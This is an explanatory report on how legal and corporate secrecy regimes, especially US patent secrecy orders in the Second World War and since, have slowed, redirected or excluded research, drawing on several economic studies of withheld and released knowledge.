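# How Secrecy Changes the Pace and Direction of Safety-Relevant Research

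## What is a secrecy regime, and how can it change research?

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered that two patent applications for cryptographic inventions be kept secret, and it didn't grant the patents until 2000 (Gross, 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). For more than half a century, no outsider could lawfully read the designs, build on them or point out their mistakes.

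A secrecy regime is a set of legal or corporate rules that determine who may know, use or publish a piece of research. Governments and companies adopt these rules to deny knowledge to rivals. The rules also restrict or exclude researchers who aren't rivals, which changes what people study, who studies it and how fast the work goes.

### The forms secrecy takes

Classification is a government's formal restriction of information to people it has authorised. In the United States, most of it rests on a presidential executive order, as the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010) explains, and an official must decide that information meets the criteria before the restriction applies. A reader then needs a security clearance, which is government permission for a named person to see classified information, and usually a "need to know" as well. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme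 that built the atomic bomb, enforced need to know strictly. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes its rule that workers could have only the information their own job required, a practice usually called compartmentalisation.

Nuclear information falls under a harsher rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's definition of *Restricted Data* covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born secret", or "born classified", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created, without anyone having to stamp it, even if its creator has never worked for the government. As Quist points out, private researchers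 could in principle produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it because they lack a clearance. In practice the rule is milder, because regulations from 1998 require the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, in writing, before privately generated information counts as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes.

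A secrecy order from a patent office forbids an applicant to disclose an invention and suspends the patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made this wartime power permanent in the United States. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure in the chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing a private invention might harm national security, the Commissioner shows the application to the defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner must issue the order. The order lasts at most one year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by affirming that the national interest still requires it. In wartime or a declared emergency, the order stays in force without renewal.

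The owner of the application may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation from the agency that asked for secrecy. If the two sides don't settle, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of the amount it considers just. An applicant who publishes anyway, or files abroad without consent, risks forfeiting the invention and going to prison.

The remaining forms lean less on compulsion, or on a different kind of it:

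- Prepublication review is the submission of a paper to an agency before it is published, by duty or by agreement. Former holders of clearances often owe it; some academic cryptographers accepted it voluntarily after disputes with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency.
- Export control limits the transfer of technical data to foreigners and leaves the data open at home. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* treats the US arms-export regulations alongside patent law and the Atomic Energy Act as controls on science. For a laboratory with foreign students the difference from classification can be small, because showing them the data may count as an export.
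- Trade secrecy is a company's own regime, which it builds from contracts, restricted access and the threat of a lawsuit. The law punishes theft. It offers no protection against a competitor who finds the same thing by honest work.
- Voluntary withholding needs no law at all.

The best-known case of scientists voluntarily withholding research comes from nuclear physics. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began urging colleagues not to publish on uranium fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. This first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. By June 1940, however, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers and sending the sensitive ones to only a few readers. The papers would eventually appear in print under their original dates, so their authors kept their claim to priority.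 Quist stresses that the government had neither urged this nor taken part in it.

### How much patent secrecy there is in peacetime

According to figures that Gross cites, the US patent office issued 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. During the Second World War the rate was roughly one in 25.

The number of new secrecy orders is a poor guide to the total, because old orders accumulate. The latest official counts are in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table that the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, publishes using figures it obtains from the patent office. "John Doe" orders are those imposed on private inventors.

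| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Only informal sources cover fiscal 2025. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* puts the total at 6,543, with 18 new John Doe orders. The web article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) gives the same total and lists 102 new orders and 30 rescissions, in figures evidently added after it was first published. Adding the new orders to the official 2024 total and subtracting the rescissions gives exactly 6,543, so the figures are probably right. They would make the 2024 jump look like a single bad year rather than a new level.

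The one-year term has little effect. Over the five years in the table, agencies lifted 81 orders out of a stock of about 6,000. They have sometimes lifted orders faster, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 77 rescissions in fiscal 2018 alone. Inventors seldom petition to have an order rescinded. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice in the government's official gazette, gives an estimate of about five petitions a year. The patent office passes each one to a defence agency for decision.

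These totals include more than suppressed private science. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions the government sponsored. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were of the mildest type, which restricts export but otherwise leaves the invention as usable as possible. The subjects the orders cover are harder to establish because the agencies have not released their current criteria.

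### Five effects on research

Secrecy first of all withholds the results that follow-on research would build on. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention, and a secrecy order prevents both. Some legal scholars doubt that the description is worth much to the public, because inventors have reasons not to read patents and can find most of the content elsewhere. Gross partly answers this doubt by pointing out that a secrecy order also forbids the talks, articles and products from which others would have learned the same thing.

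Secrecy also changes what inventors choose to work on. A firm that receives a secrecy order from the patent office cannot patent, publish or freely sell its new device, so it will probably spend its next research budget in a field where such orders are unlikely. Gross found this shift among American firms after the war. Some established companies may gain, though, because they already protect their methods by trade secrecy and lose little from an order, while the same policy may hold back their competitors.

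People duplicate work when they cannot find out what others have already done. The US Navy was developing thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, before 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not use it until 1944, and the Navy's physicist Ross Gunn apparently never received the information he requested from the Project. Szilard later told a Senate committee that at least two scientists broke the rules to tell the Project about the Navy's work, after which J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory officially requested the information it already had and made an official study of it (testimony reproduced in Quist).

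Errors last longer when critics cannot see the work. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, staff handled solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one place. The chemist Harold Urey testified in 1945 that they learned of this danger only because a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory happened to visit. But Quist reports, from a private communication, that the staff had known of the hazard and designed for it, and that later measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe. Still, the visitor persuaded them to widen the safety margin. The case is poor evidence that a disaster was narrowly avoided, but it does show how a safety check can come to depend on luck.

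Finally, secrecy excludes people. Before 1954, private companies could generally see Restricted Data only for defence work, so they could not develop nuclear power on their own. Congress loosened the rule for that reason. But exclusion continued in the 1960s, when four companies that were privately studying gas centrifuges for enriching uranium stopped at the Atomic Energy Commission's request.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made a counterargument. He said that leading scientists with a view of the whole project "would never do their own job", because too much in it would have interested them. Groves enforced the rules and so had reason to defend them, but his point is fair for a project with a fixed goal and a deadline. It is much weaker for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which side interests will matter.

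### Pace and direction

Secrecy changes the pace of research when it makes the same work happen earlier or later than it otherwise would have, and changes the direction when it leads researchers to do different work.

Szilard complained that secrecy slowed the bomb project. American scientists, he testified, should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium (the isotope U-235) for a bomb, but compartmentalisation kept them from combining what they knew. British scientists, who worked without such barriers, reached that conclusion and told the US government in the middle of 1941. By his account, the rules delayed the work by most of a year. Szilard openly opposed the rules, and we can't know what would have happened without them, but Quist accepts that they caused a significant delay in at least this instance.

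Graphite is the clearest example of secrecy changing the direction of research. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor and so keeps the chain reaction going. German physicists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it for their key experiments. The Americans built with graphite. Publication might have corrected the German error, so secrecy worked as the Americans intended. But secrecy can also keep errors in a country's own programme from being corrected.

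Estimating the harm from secrecy requires distinguishing delays in research from changes in its direction. A delay ends, at least in principle, when the secret comes out, but a change of direction may last longer because by then people have trained, bought equipment and built careers around a different line of research.

### Capabilities and safety techniques

Safety-relevant research is work that changes how much harm a technology can do, or how well people can prevent that harm. It includes research on capabilities and on safety techniques. In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability is something a system can do, or the knowledge needed to make the system do it. A safety technique is a method for preventing, detecting or limiting harm from a technology.

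The same result can be useful for both safety and capability. The amount of enriched uranium that will start a chain reaction is a safety limit to a plant operator and a design figure to a bomb maker. A test of whether an AI model can break into a computer network lets the developer add safeguards, but it may also give an attacker a method that works. A rule like "publish safety, withhold capability" therefore does not work for every paper.

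Publishing a safety technique can also be harmful. In 1980 Congress let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold unclassified details of how power companies guard their nuclear material, because a saboteur could use them. Quist records that legislators rejected a test that required only that disclosure "could have" a significant adverse effect, because they feared it would let the commission withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm. They instead required that the harm "could reasonably be expected".

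### Why the effects are hard to measure

In a chapter on the adverse impacts of classification, also in *Security Classification of Information*, Quist argues that classification puts up barriers "to friend as well as to foe" and slows the advance of knowledge. Few people in the field would deny that the barriers exist, but how much they slow research has been a matter of opinion for most of the period. Taylor's *A study of the effects of security classification restrictions on technical communication* (1973) found strong feelings on the subject and "little objective information".

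Secrecy is hard to study partly because results that are still secret, and inventions that firms decided not to patent, appear in no database. Researchers using patent records cannot easily tell whether a company stopped inventing or kept inventing in secret.

Selection is a deeper problem for measuring the effects of secrecy, because officials try to make the most important results secret. Gross compared wartime patents that had been under secrecy orders with others from the same technical class and filing year. The secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations in later patents, about 2.6 more on an average of 4.6. This is more likely because reviewers were good at spotting inventions that mattered than because secrecy encourages follow-on research. Even patents that they had considered for secrecy but left open drew more citations than ordinary patents.

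Simply comparing secret work with open work will therefore tend to hide the harm secrecy does, and may even make secrecy look beneficial. A better test is to compare secret results that stayed hidden for different lengths of time. This requires many secrets of similar importance and a release date that did not depend on their merits. The US government came close to meeting both conditions in 1945, when it lifted nearly all of its wartime patent secrecy orders at once.

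## What did secret patents in the Second World War do to later invention?

Gross, an economist at Duke University, used that mass release to estimate how the orders affected American invention. Long secrecy reduced later work on some inventions, and small firms that received many orders tended to leave the fields those orders covered. Firms with government research contracts showed little of either effect. The orders also seem to have kept new technology out of print until the war ended, as intended.

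### The wartime programme

Congress passed Public Law 700 on 1 July 1940, seventeen months before the United States entered the war, reviving a power it had first granted in 1917. The law let the Commissioner of Patents order that an invention be kept secret and withhold the patent if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". A secrecy order had no fixed term. An applicant who disobeyed could lose the patent and, after an amendment in August 1941, also risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The amendment also barred inventors from applying for foreign patents on any American invention without permission, even if they had received no order.

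Patent office examiners first picked out applications related to national defence. These went to technical staff at the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research contracts. A recommendation from any one agency was enough to produce a secrecy order. A reviewer at the War Production Board wrote that he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information. The applicant received a standard letter and had no right of appeal.

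The letter suggested that the applicant offer the invention to the government. Without that offer, an important invention could go unused, because the reviewers had sworn not to share what they read. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that owners had offered 5,078 inventions by the end of March 1945. Owners could later sue for compensation if the government had used their invention, but only a handful did, and most of those suits failed.

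Orders were much harder to lift than to impose. All four agencies had to agree, which could take two to six months, and an official observed in 1945 that they naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. Most orders therefore lasted until the end of the war.

By mid-June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, more than 9,000 of them between 1942 and 1944. The orders were far more common in some fields than in others. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, they covered 45 percent in cryptography, 38 percent in radar and 29 percent in synthetic resins and rubber. In each of these fields' peak year, the share was above 60 percent.

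On 30 August 1945 a new Commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the agencies and rescinded all outstanding orders, effective 30 November. The agencies had 90 days to name exceptions. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

### Why a common end date allows a test

Reviewers had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, and Gross used the orders' common end date to get around this problem. An application from 1940 could spend years under an order, while one from the spring of 1945 spent months. If reviewers favoured important inventions to the same degree throughout the war, this selection should raise citations equally for early and late secret patents, and any remaining difference should come from the length of secrecy.

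For each filing year, he therefore measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same patent class (the office's subject heading). He then looked at how that gap changed between 1940 and 1945 filings. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected all the patents in a class and year, such as a post-war boom in electronics.

Gross used the archives of three wartime agencies to identify 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Some of the secret patents Gross could not identify must be counted among the open ones, which would make the measured effects too small. Gross also found 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy and left open. These served as a check, since any effect of the review itself should appear in them too.

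At that time the patent office published an invention only when it granted the patent. Secrecy orders delayed the grant by about 2.5 years for applications filed in 1940 and 2.3 years for those filed in 1941, roughly doubling the normal wait. For 1944 and 1945 filings, the delay was too small to distinguish from zero. By then the office had become so slow that even a 1945 application without a secrecy order took four years on average.

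An order also silenced the inventor, but for less time than the filing dates suggest. On the surviving review forms, secret applications filed in 1940 had waited an average of 2.35 years before the agencies considered them, compared with about two months for those filed in 1945. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the typical order lasted about three years for applications filed in 1940, 1941 or 1942, and about half a year for those filed in 1945. There is therefore no reason to expect much difference among the first three filing years.

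### The loss of follow-on invention

Citations in later patents serve here as the measure of follow-on invention. In the 1940s, patent examiners rather than inventors added most of these citations, while searching for earlier work close to the application under review. A citation therefore shows that somebody later invented something closely related, but not that they had read the earlier patent.

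The table gives the main results. The citation columns show how the gap between secret and open patents changed, in percentage points, compared with the gap for 1940 filings.

| Filing year | Extra years to grant for secret patents | Chance of any citation: owners without OSRD contracts | Chance of any citation: OSRD contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | baseline | baseline |
| 1941 | 2.3 | +2.6 | −5.0 |
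| 1942 | 1.3 | +4.8 | −1.6 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +8.6 | −4.0 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +12.9 | −1.6 |

Among owners without contracts, only the 1943 and 1945 figures differ from the baseline by more than chance would readily explain. People usually quote the 1945 figure, often loosely. *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the later patents as "nearly 15 percent" more likely to be cited. That increase is relative to the usual rate in this group, where 86 percent of patents received at least one citation by 1979. The absolute difference is 12.9 percentage points, with a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 22 points.

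Secret patents from 1945 also received roughly 1.65 times as many citations in total as those from 1940, according to Gross, although the appendix table behind that figure gives 1.77. Both ratios are rougher than the 12.9-point figure because the calculation compares patents across classes. Short secrecy raised the chance of receiving at least one or two citations but had no detectable effect on the chance of receiving four or more. Long secrecy seems to have left modestly useful inventions with no successors, but there is little sign that it held back the most influential ones.

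The obvious alternative explanation is that reviewers became better at choosing which inventions to keep secret. The 2019 version reports that they erred on the side of caution early in the war, when they did not know "which way the cat would jump". If they kept many unimportant inventions secret in 1940, those patents would have attracted fewer citations however long they stayed secret.

Several checks count against the possibility that inventions kept secret later in the war were better. The length of a patent document predicts its citations, and secret patents did not grow longer relative to open ones as the war went on. The share of reviewed applications that received secrecy orders rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, so reviewers were probably not becoming more selective, unless examiners had started sending them better applications. Patents that reviewers considered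 and left open show no similar rise in citations.

The most persuasive check uses firms' citations of their own patents. A firm knew about its own secret inventions, so secrecy should not have stopped it from building on them. Better selection, however, should have raised these citations along with the rest. The rise was clear only in citations from other owners, so selection alone is an unlikely explanation, although the estimate for self-citations is too imprecise to rule out a small increase.

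### A lost generation

Gross then examined when the missing citations would have appeared. A secret patent from 1945 was 23 percentage points more likely than one from 1940 to be cited by patents filed three years after it, and 19 points more likely to be cited by those filed four years after it. The difference was about 10 points at five years, which could be due to chance, and had disappeared at 20 years.

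He interprets this as a generation of follow-on work that was never done. The sealed inventions did not go on attracting fewer citations for decades, as they should have if they had been permanently forgotten. Nor did the patents kept secret longest show a later surplus of citations, as they should have if inventors had merely postponed the same work. The estimates for later years are too imprecise to settle the matter, but they are more consistent with work that was never done than with work that was delayed.

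The patent office began printing citations on new patents only in February 1947, which matters most for the early filings. An open patent filed in 1940 had usually been published by 1943, and any citations it received over the next few years are missing from the data. A secret patent filed in the same year could hardly have received any in that time. The missing years therefore probably make the overall loss from secrecy look smaller than it was. They also weaken the evidence on timing, because patents filed three or four years after a 1940 application count only if the office took until 1947 to grant them.

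To avoid relying on citations, Gross traced words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, such as "semiconductor" and "ultrasonic", through later titles. Among owners without contracts, new words from secret patents filed in 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than new words from open ones, while those from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 appeared in more. This agrees with the citation results, but the test would be weak evidence on its own because secret patents introduced fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new word stems.

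### The contractors

No such loss is visible among the OSRD's contractors. They made up 0.2 percent of patent owners in the 1940s, but they included Bell Labs, General Electric, Westinghouse and Du Pont, and held between 60 and 80 percent of the secret patents. When Gross pooled all owners, the difference between 1940 and 1945 filings shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The measured loss of follow-on invention is therefore limited to the minority of secret patents whose owners were outside the government's research effort.

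One likely reason is that contractors could share secret inventions. The owner of a secret application could petition to show it to "reliable and responsible persons" if development or manufacture required this. The owner had to state the purpose and vouch for the recipients. Correspondence from 1943 indicates that OSRD contractors could ask to disclose inventions, especially to military suppliers. A representative of the Petroleum Administration for War said in 1945 that officials had worked out general permits for exchanging information in the oil industry, because strict secrecy would have hampered the industry "enormously".

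Gross's 2019 version includes a more direct test, based on synthetic rubber, that the final version omits. Twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four big rubber companies, which had been fighting over patents, agreed to share technical information and license each other's inventions. If sharing undid the effect of secrecy, these companies' later patents should have come to resemble one another's secret inventions, while outsiders' patents should not have.

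Gross compared the text of rubber patents filed between 1939 and 1947 with earlier patents from the five companies. In general, the later patents resembled the secret inventions less than the open ones. Members and outsiders did not differ before the agreement or just after it, but by the later stages of the war the members' patents had become more similar to the group's secret inventions. That delay is plausible, since a company needs time to turn a rival's information into its own invention.

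The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that controlled circulation (releasing a secret to approved people who can use it) may preserve much of the follow-on work that full secrecy would prevent. The contractors were mostly large companies with many lines of research and a government customer, so their inventions might have found successors without any sharing. There is no list of which inventions they shared, or with whom, so nobody can check whether the shared inventions were the ones that later patents built on. The rubber companies also exchanged patent licences at the same time as information, and a company that may legally use a rival's process has a reason to work on it that is unrelated to secrecy.

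Contractors may still have suffered a loss too small to detect. Their results are imprecise enough to allow one about half as large as the loss among other owners. The 2019 version also found that secret patents from 1945 reached half of their eventual citations from other owners nearly two years sooner than those from 1940, in a sample where contractors held most of the secret patents. The successors to contractors' patents may therefore have come later, even if there were no fewer of them. The data do support a difference between the two groups, since a direct comparison gives a gap of 18 points in the effect, well beyond the margin of error.

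Controlled circulation also left out some inventors. The rubber agreement helped its members learn from one another, but it did nothing for a small firm or a university chemist with a better idea.

### Firms that left the field

The effect on the direction of research lasted longer. Gross studied patent owners that had worked in a technology field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in it during the war. He compared how likely they were to file patents in that field before and after the war, and how the change varied with the share of their wartime applications placed under secrecy orders.

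The owners who left the field were those with more than three-quarters of their applications under secrecy orders. Compared with owners who had a quarter or less, their chance of patenting in the field fell by 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and 24 points in 1956–60. Among owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the falls were 54, 55 and 35 points. Contractors showed no statistically significant decline.

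A small firm had reason to leave, since without a government customer it might earn nothing from an invention it had to keep secret. Secrecy orders could also make a firm lose its position abroad. National Cash Register was threatened with the loss of its British patent rights unless it pursued an application that the American order forbade.

Even so, the numbers probably overstate the effect. An owner whose only wartime application in a field was sealed counts as 100 percent affected, but may already have been losing interest in the field. A growing firm with dozens of applications would almost always have a lower share sealed. The problem is clearer among owners whose pre-war patents were all in one field. Those who received many secrecy orders became much less likely to patent anything after the war, but most of that gap had already opened by 1935–39, before the programme existed.

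Gross thinks that these owners cut back on invention rather than merely stopping patenting. Other research suggests that large firms are the most ready to replace patents with trade secrets, so if the owners had only switched to trade secrets, the large ones should have reacted most. The argument is reasonable, but its evidence is indirect. Even if the owners kept inventing in secret, the public lost the descriptions that their patents would have published.

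Some firms may have stayed away after the orders ended in 1945 because going back was too expensive. Some may also have expected more orders, since the government kept the power to seal inventions and Congress made that power permanent in 1951. If so, the long absence was partly a response to peacetime policy.

The effect on whole fields is less clear. Patenting in the most heavily affected classes grew quickly before the war and again after it, with no sign of a fall in the total apart from a dip in 1946–48, which demobilisation could explain. The 2019 version found that newcomers' share of patents in those classes fell by nearly 10 percent after the war and took almost a decade to recover. This result deserves less confidence than the others because the final version leaves it out.

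### Whether the orders kept technology out of view

The best evidence on sales comes from the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. Gross searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war, 45 of them in secret patents. The 1944 catalogue contained 50 of the 527 terms from open patents and none of the 45 from secret ones. In 1946 the counts were 59 and one. By 1955 they were 81 and six, so the rates were nearly equal, at about 15% and 13%.

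The orders may have kept Du Pont from selling its own inventions, or from buying and licensing those of other firms. The company may also have sold the products under less revealing names. The result is fragile because it rests on only 45 secret terms, and part of it weakened when Gross allowed for one-letter errors in the scanned text. Even if the products were missing from the market, customers may have found substitutes, so the loss to the public could have been smaller than the loss to the firms.

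A broader test used Google's database of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in print than words from open ones. Their use jumped in 1945, and they stayed more common for at least the next ten years. In his summary of the research, Gross lists "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" among them. Words from patents that reviewers had considered and left open showed no such jump. A similar search through the full text of open patents also found a sharp rise in 1945 in the use of words from secret patents.

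This is good evidence that the subjects stayed out of public view. It is uncertain how much the patent orders contributed, because the government was also classifying its own research and would have kept radar secret without them. The absence of these subjects from American books also doesn't show that Germany or Japan lacked the information, since they could have learned it from spies or reached the same results in their own laboratories.

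### Limits of the wartime case

The war also changed invention in many other ways. Patent applications had fallen by almost half by 1943, as firms moved people and money into production. Comparing patents from the same class and year removes effects that were the same for secret and open inventions. But a firm that lost a patent to a secrecy order in wartime could often turn to military contracts, while in peacetime it might have no alternative, so similar orders could do more harm today. They could also do less, because inventors in 1943 had few other ways to learn what a sealed patent contained.

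The orders also lasted only three years. That was long enough to produce a measurable loss, and Gross points out that the effects might have been very different if the programme had lasted longer or had run at its 1943 intensity throughout.

Gross's study excludes the inventions that stayed secret longest, which were patents from the Manhattan Project. The mass release did not apply to them, and they typically waited 10 to 12 years for a grant regardless of filing year. Because their secrecy had no common end date, there were no short-lived secrets to compare with the long ones. The best measurement of the harm from secrecy therefore comes from radar, rubber and radio, and omits the technology that the government guarded most closely.

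## What do other studies of withheld and released knowledge show?

Most of the other evidence agrees with Gross's wartime result. When inventors and scientists can't see recent work, or see it late, they build on it less. But only one of the other studies looks at inventions that a government forced into secrecy. The rest look at publications that reached readers late or were difficult and expensive to get.

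### Secrecy orders in peacetime

While Gross compared long and short periods of secrecy, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) compared secrecy with openness. It used 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the US government kept secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and later released.

Outsiders cannot cite a patent while it is secret, so the economists counted citations to the earlier patents that each secret invention had drawn on. Suppose a radar patent from 1980 leads to an improvement in 1988. If the patent office publishes the improvement, other inventors may take up the same line of work and cite the 1980 patent. Fewer should do so if a secrecy order keeps the improvement from being published.

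For each secret patent, the study found open patents in the same technical class and filing year, handled by examiners who had also dealt with secret applications. It then matched the earlier patents that the two groups built on by class, filing year and exact number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order. The main comparison covers orders that lasted at least three years and includes 505 earlier patents behind secret inventions and 1,244 behind open ones.

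While the order was in force, the patents behind secret inventions received 1.35 fewer citations, which the study reports as a 41 percent reduction. That percentage is relative to the average for all the patents, including the affected ones. The loss is about 36 percent relative to the comparison patents alone, and 29 percent in a statistical model better suited to counts, so roughly a third is a fair estimate.

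Citations to the earlier patents behind the inventions did not recover after the inventions were released. In the five years after publication, those patents gained 1.34 citations on average, against 2.51 for the comparison group, and even in the fourth and fifth years they gained only about half as many. De Rassenfosse and colleagues, like Gross, see a lost generation of inventions. But the gap may also have persisted after secrecy ended because the secret inventions belonged to slower lines of work from the start, a difference the matching could have missed.

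Evidence from short secrecy orders makes that less likely. At the time, the patent office published nothing until it granted a patent, so an order of less than a year hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. If the secret inventions simply came from slower fields, the gap should appear for these short orders too. The economists found no statistically significant gap, although their estimate for the period when the orders were in force is too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

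Citations from defence contractors fell by about 27 percent of their average, and citations from everyone else by about 72 percent. This is evidence against the explanation that firms kept inventing but stopped patenting. Contractors would have been the most likely to do that, since they knew the most about secrecy orders. Their citations probably fell less because they had more ways to hear about other people's secret inventions. The wartime study also found that contractors fared better, but as owners of secret inventions rather than as users.

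The effect of secrecy also varied with distance. Among patents with American owners, secrecy had no clear effect on citations from within 500 kilometres but reduced those from more than 1,000 kilometres away by about a third. Inventors who worked near one another may have shared enough background to reach similar ideas without reading the patent, while those far away depended more on publication.

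The main weakness is that officials chose which inventions to hide by reading them, while the economists could match only on class, date and citation counts. They also had to leave out every invention that is still secret. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. When the economists counted later patents with similar wording, they found about 24 percent fewer during the secrecy order at one similarity threshold and about 53 percent fewer at a stricter one.

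### Earlier publication and easier access

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 provides a test on a far larger scale. It required the US patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Previously, the office kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000, and it never published unsuccessful applications.

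Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 US patent applications whose owners had also applied to patent the same invention in Europe. The European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since 1977, so the law changed the timing only for the US applications. The economists held the invention constant by comparing the US and European applications before and after the law. They estimated in the working paper that the law brought publication forward by about two years, and in the journal version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) by about 1.5 years.

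After the law, US patents received 14.7 percent more citations over ten years than expected from their European twins. The gain was only 5.7 percent over five years, and over three years citations fell. The wait for the first few citations became 25 to 29 percent shorter, though part of that is almost automatic, because nobody can cite an application before it is published. Firms' citations of their own patents changed little, as one would expect if the law mainly gave outsiders new information.

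Relying on European twins also weakens the design, because every one of these inventions was already public in Europe at 18 months, both before and after the law. Hegde and colleagues therefore measured the value of a second publication in the place where American inventors usually look. They regard the result as a lower bound on the value of disclosure. Their comparison with Japanese twins supports this, since a document in Japanese was harder for Americans to use. The wait for a first citation fell by 37 percent relative to the Japanese twins, compared with 20 percent relative to the European ones in the same kind of estimate.

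Even a published patent is of little use to someone who can't get to it. Before the internet, American inventors who wanted to search the full text of patents had to travel to the patent office near Washington or one of a few designated libraries, or pay an agent. There were 20 such libraries in 1975. The patent office then set out to open at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997.

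*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared patenting within 15 miles of each new patent library with patenting around nearby libraries that held other government documents. In the five years after an opening, local inventors filed about 3.2 more successful applications per 100,000 residents each year, a rise of 18 percent. With other comparison groups, the rise ranged from 8 to 20 percent. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to describe inventions precisely, and it faded beyond commuting distance.

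Libraries applied to join the scheme, so some librarians may have applied because they saw a local boom coming. That could explain the whole result only if they predicted the year of the boom as well as the place. When the economists compared new patent libraries only with places that would get one later, the increase was still about 13 percent. In this stricter comparison, the gains were clear for small and young firms but not for large or old ones. Small firms without a government contract also suffered most from wartime secrecy orders. Unlike large companies, which can pay people to find things out, small firms often depend on what is public and close by.

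### Changes in what people study

Patent studies provide little evidence about basic science, but the First World War provides a more severe test. From 1914, the war cut Allied scientists off from those in the Central powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners). After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies and didn't formally end the boycott until June 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used entry stamps in the Harvard library to measure how late journals arrived. Before the war, a leading German journal of analytical chemistry arrived about 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917 and was still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

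Scientists largely stopped citing recent work from the enemy camp. Its share of citations fell by about 85 percent relative to work from their home country. Spite might explain some of this, but citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so the more likely reason is that scientists did not know about the new papers.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Losing access to the most cited 1 percent of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 percent. The more productive half of scientists lost far more output in absolute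 terms than the rest.

The obvious objection to this result is that war disrupts science in many ways. The result still holds when the economists allow for separate shocks to each field within each camp in each year, and when they leave out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. They cannot separate the effect of missing journals from that of missing conferences, letters and visits, so their estimate describes the loss of nearly all contact, which is more than a rule against publishing would usually cause.

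The two camps' research also diverged in subject matter. The titles of papers from opposite sides became less similar by half a standard deviation, relative to the similarity among papers from the same country. This is some of the most direct evidence that blocked communication changes the direction of research as well as its amount. It doesn't show which direction was better, since two groups that cannot talk may explore more ideas between them or may repeat each other's mistakes.

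Other evidence suggests that openness reduces repetition without making everyone work on the same thing. Hegde and colleagues found that after the 1999 law, the most similar US patents became slightly less alike, while distantly related ones became more alike. Inventors seem to have avoided duplicating their closest rivals and borrowed more from less related work. The same economists' summary for CEPR, a European network of economic researchers, cites a separate finding that fewer applications failed for overlapping with earlier patents once publication came sooner. Around the new patent libraries, too, the growth came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country.

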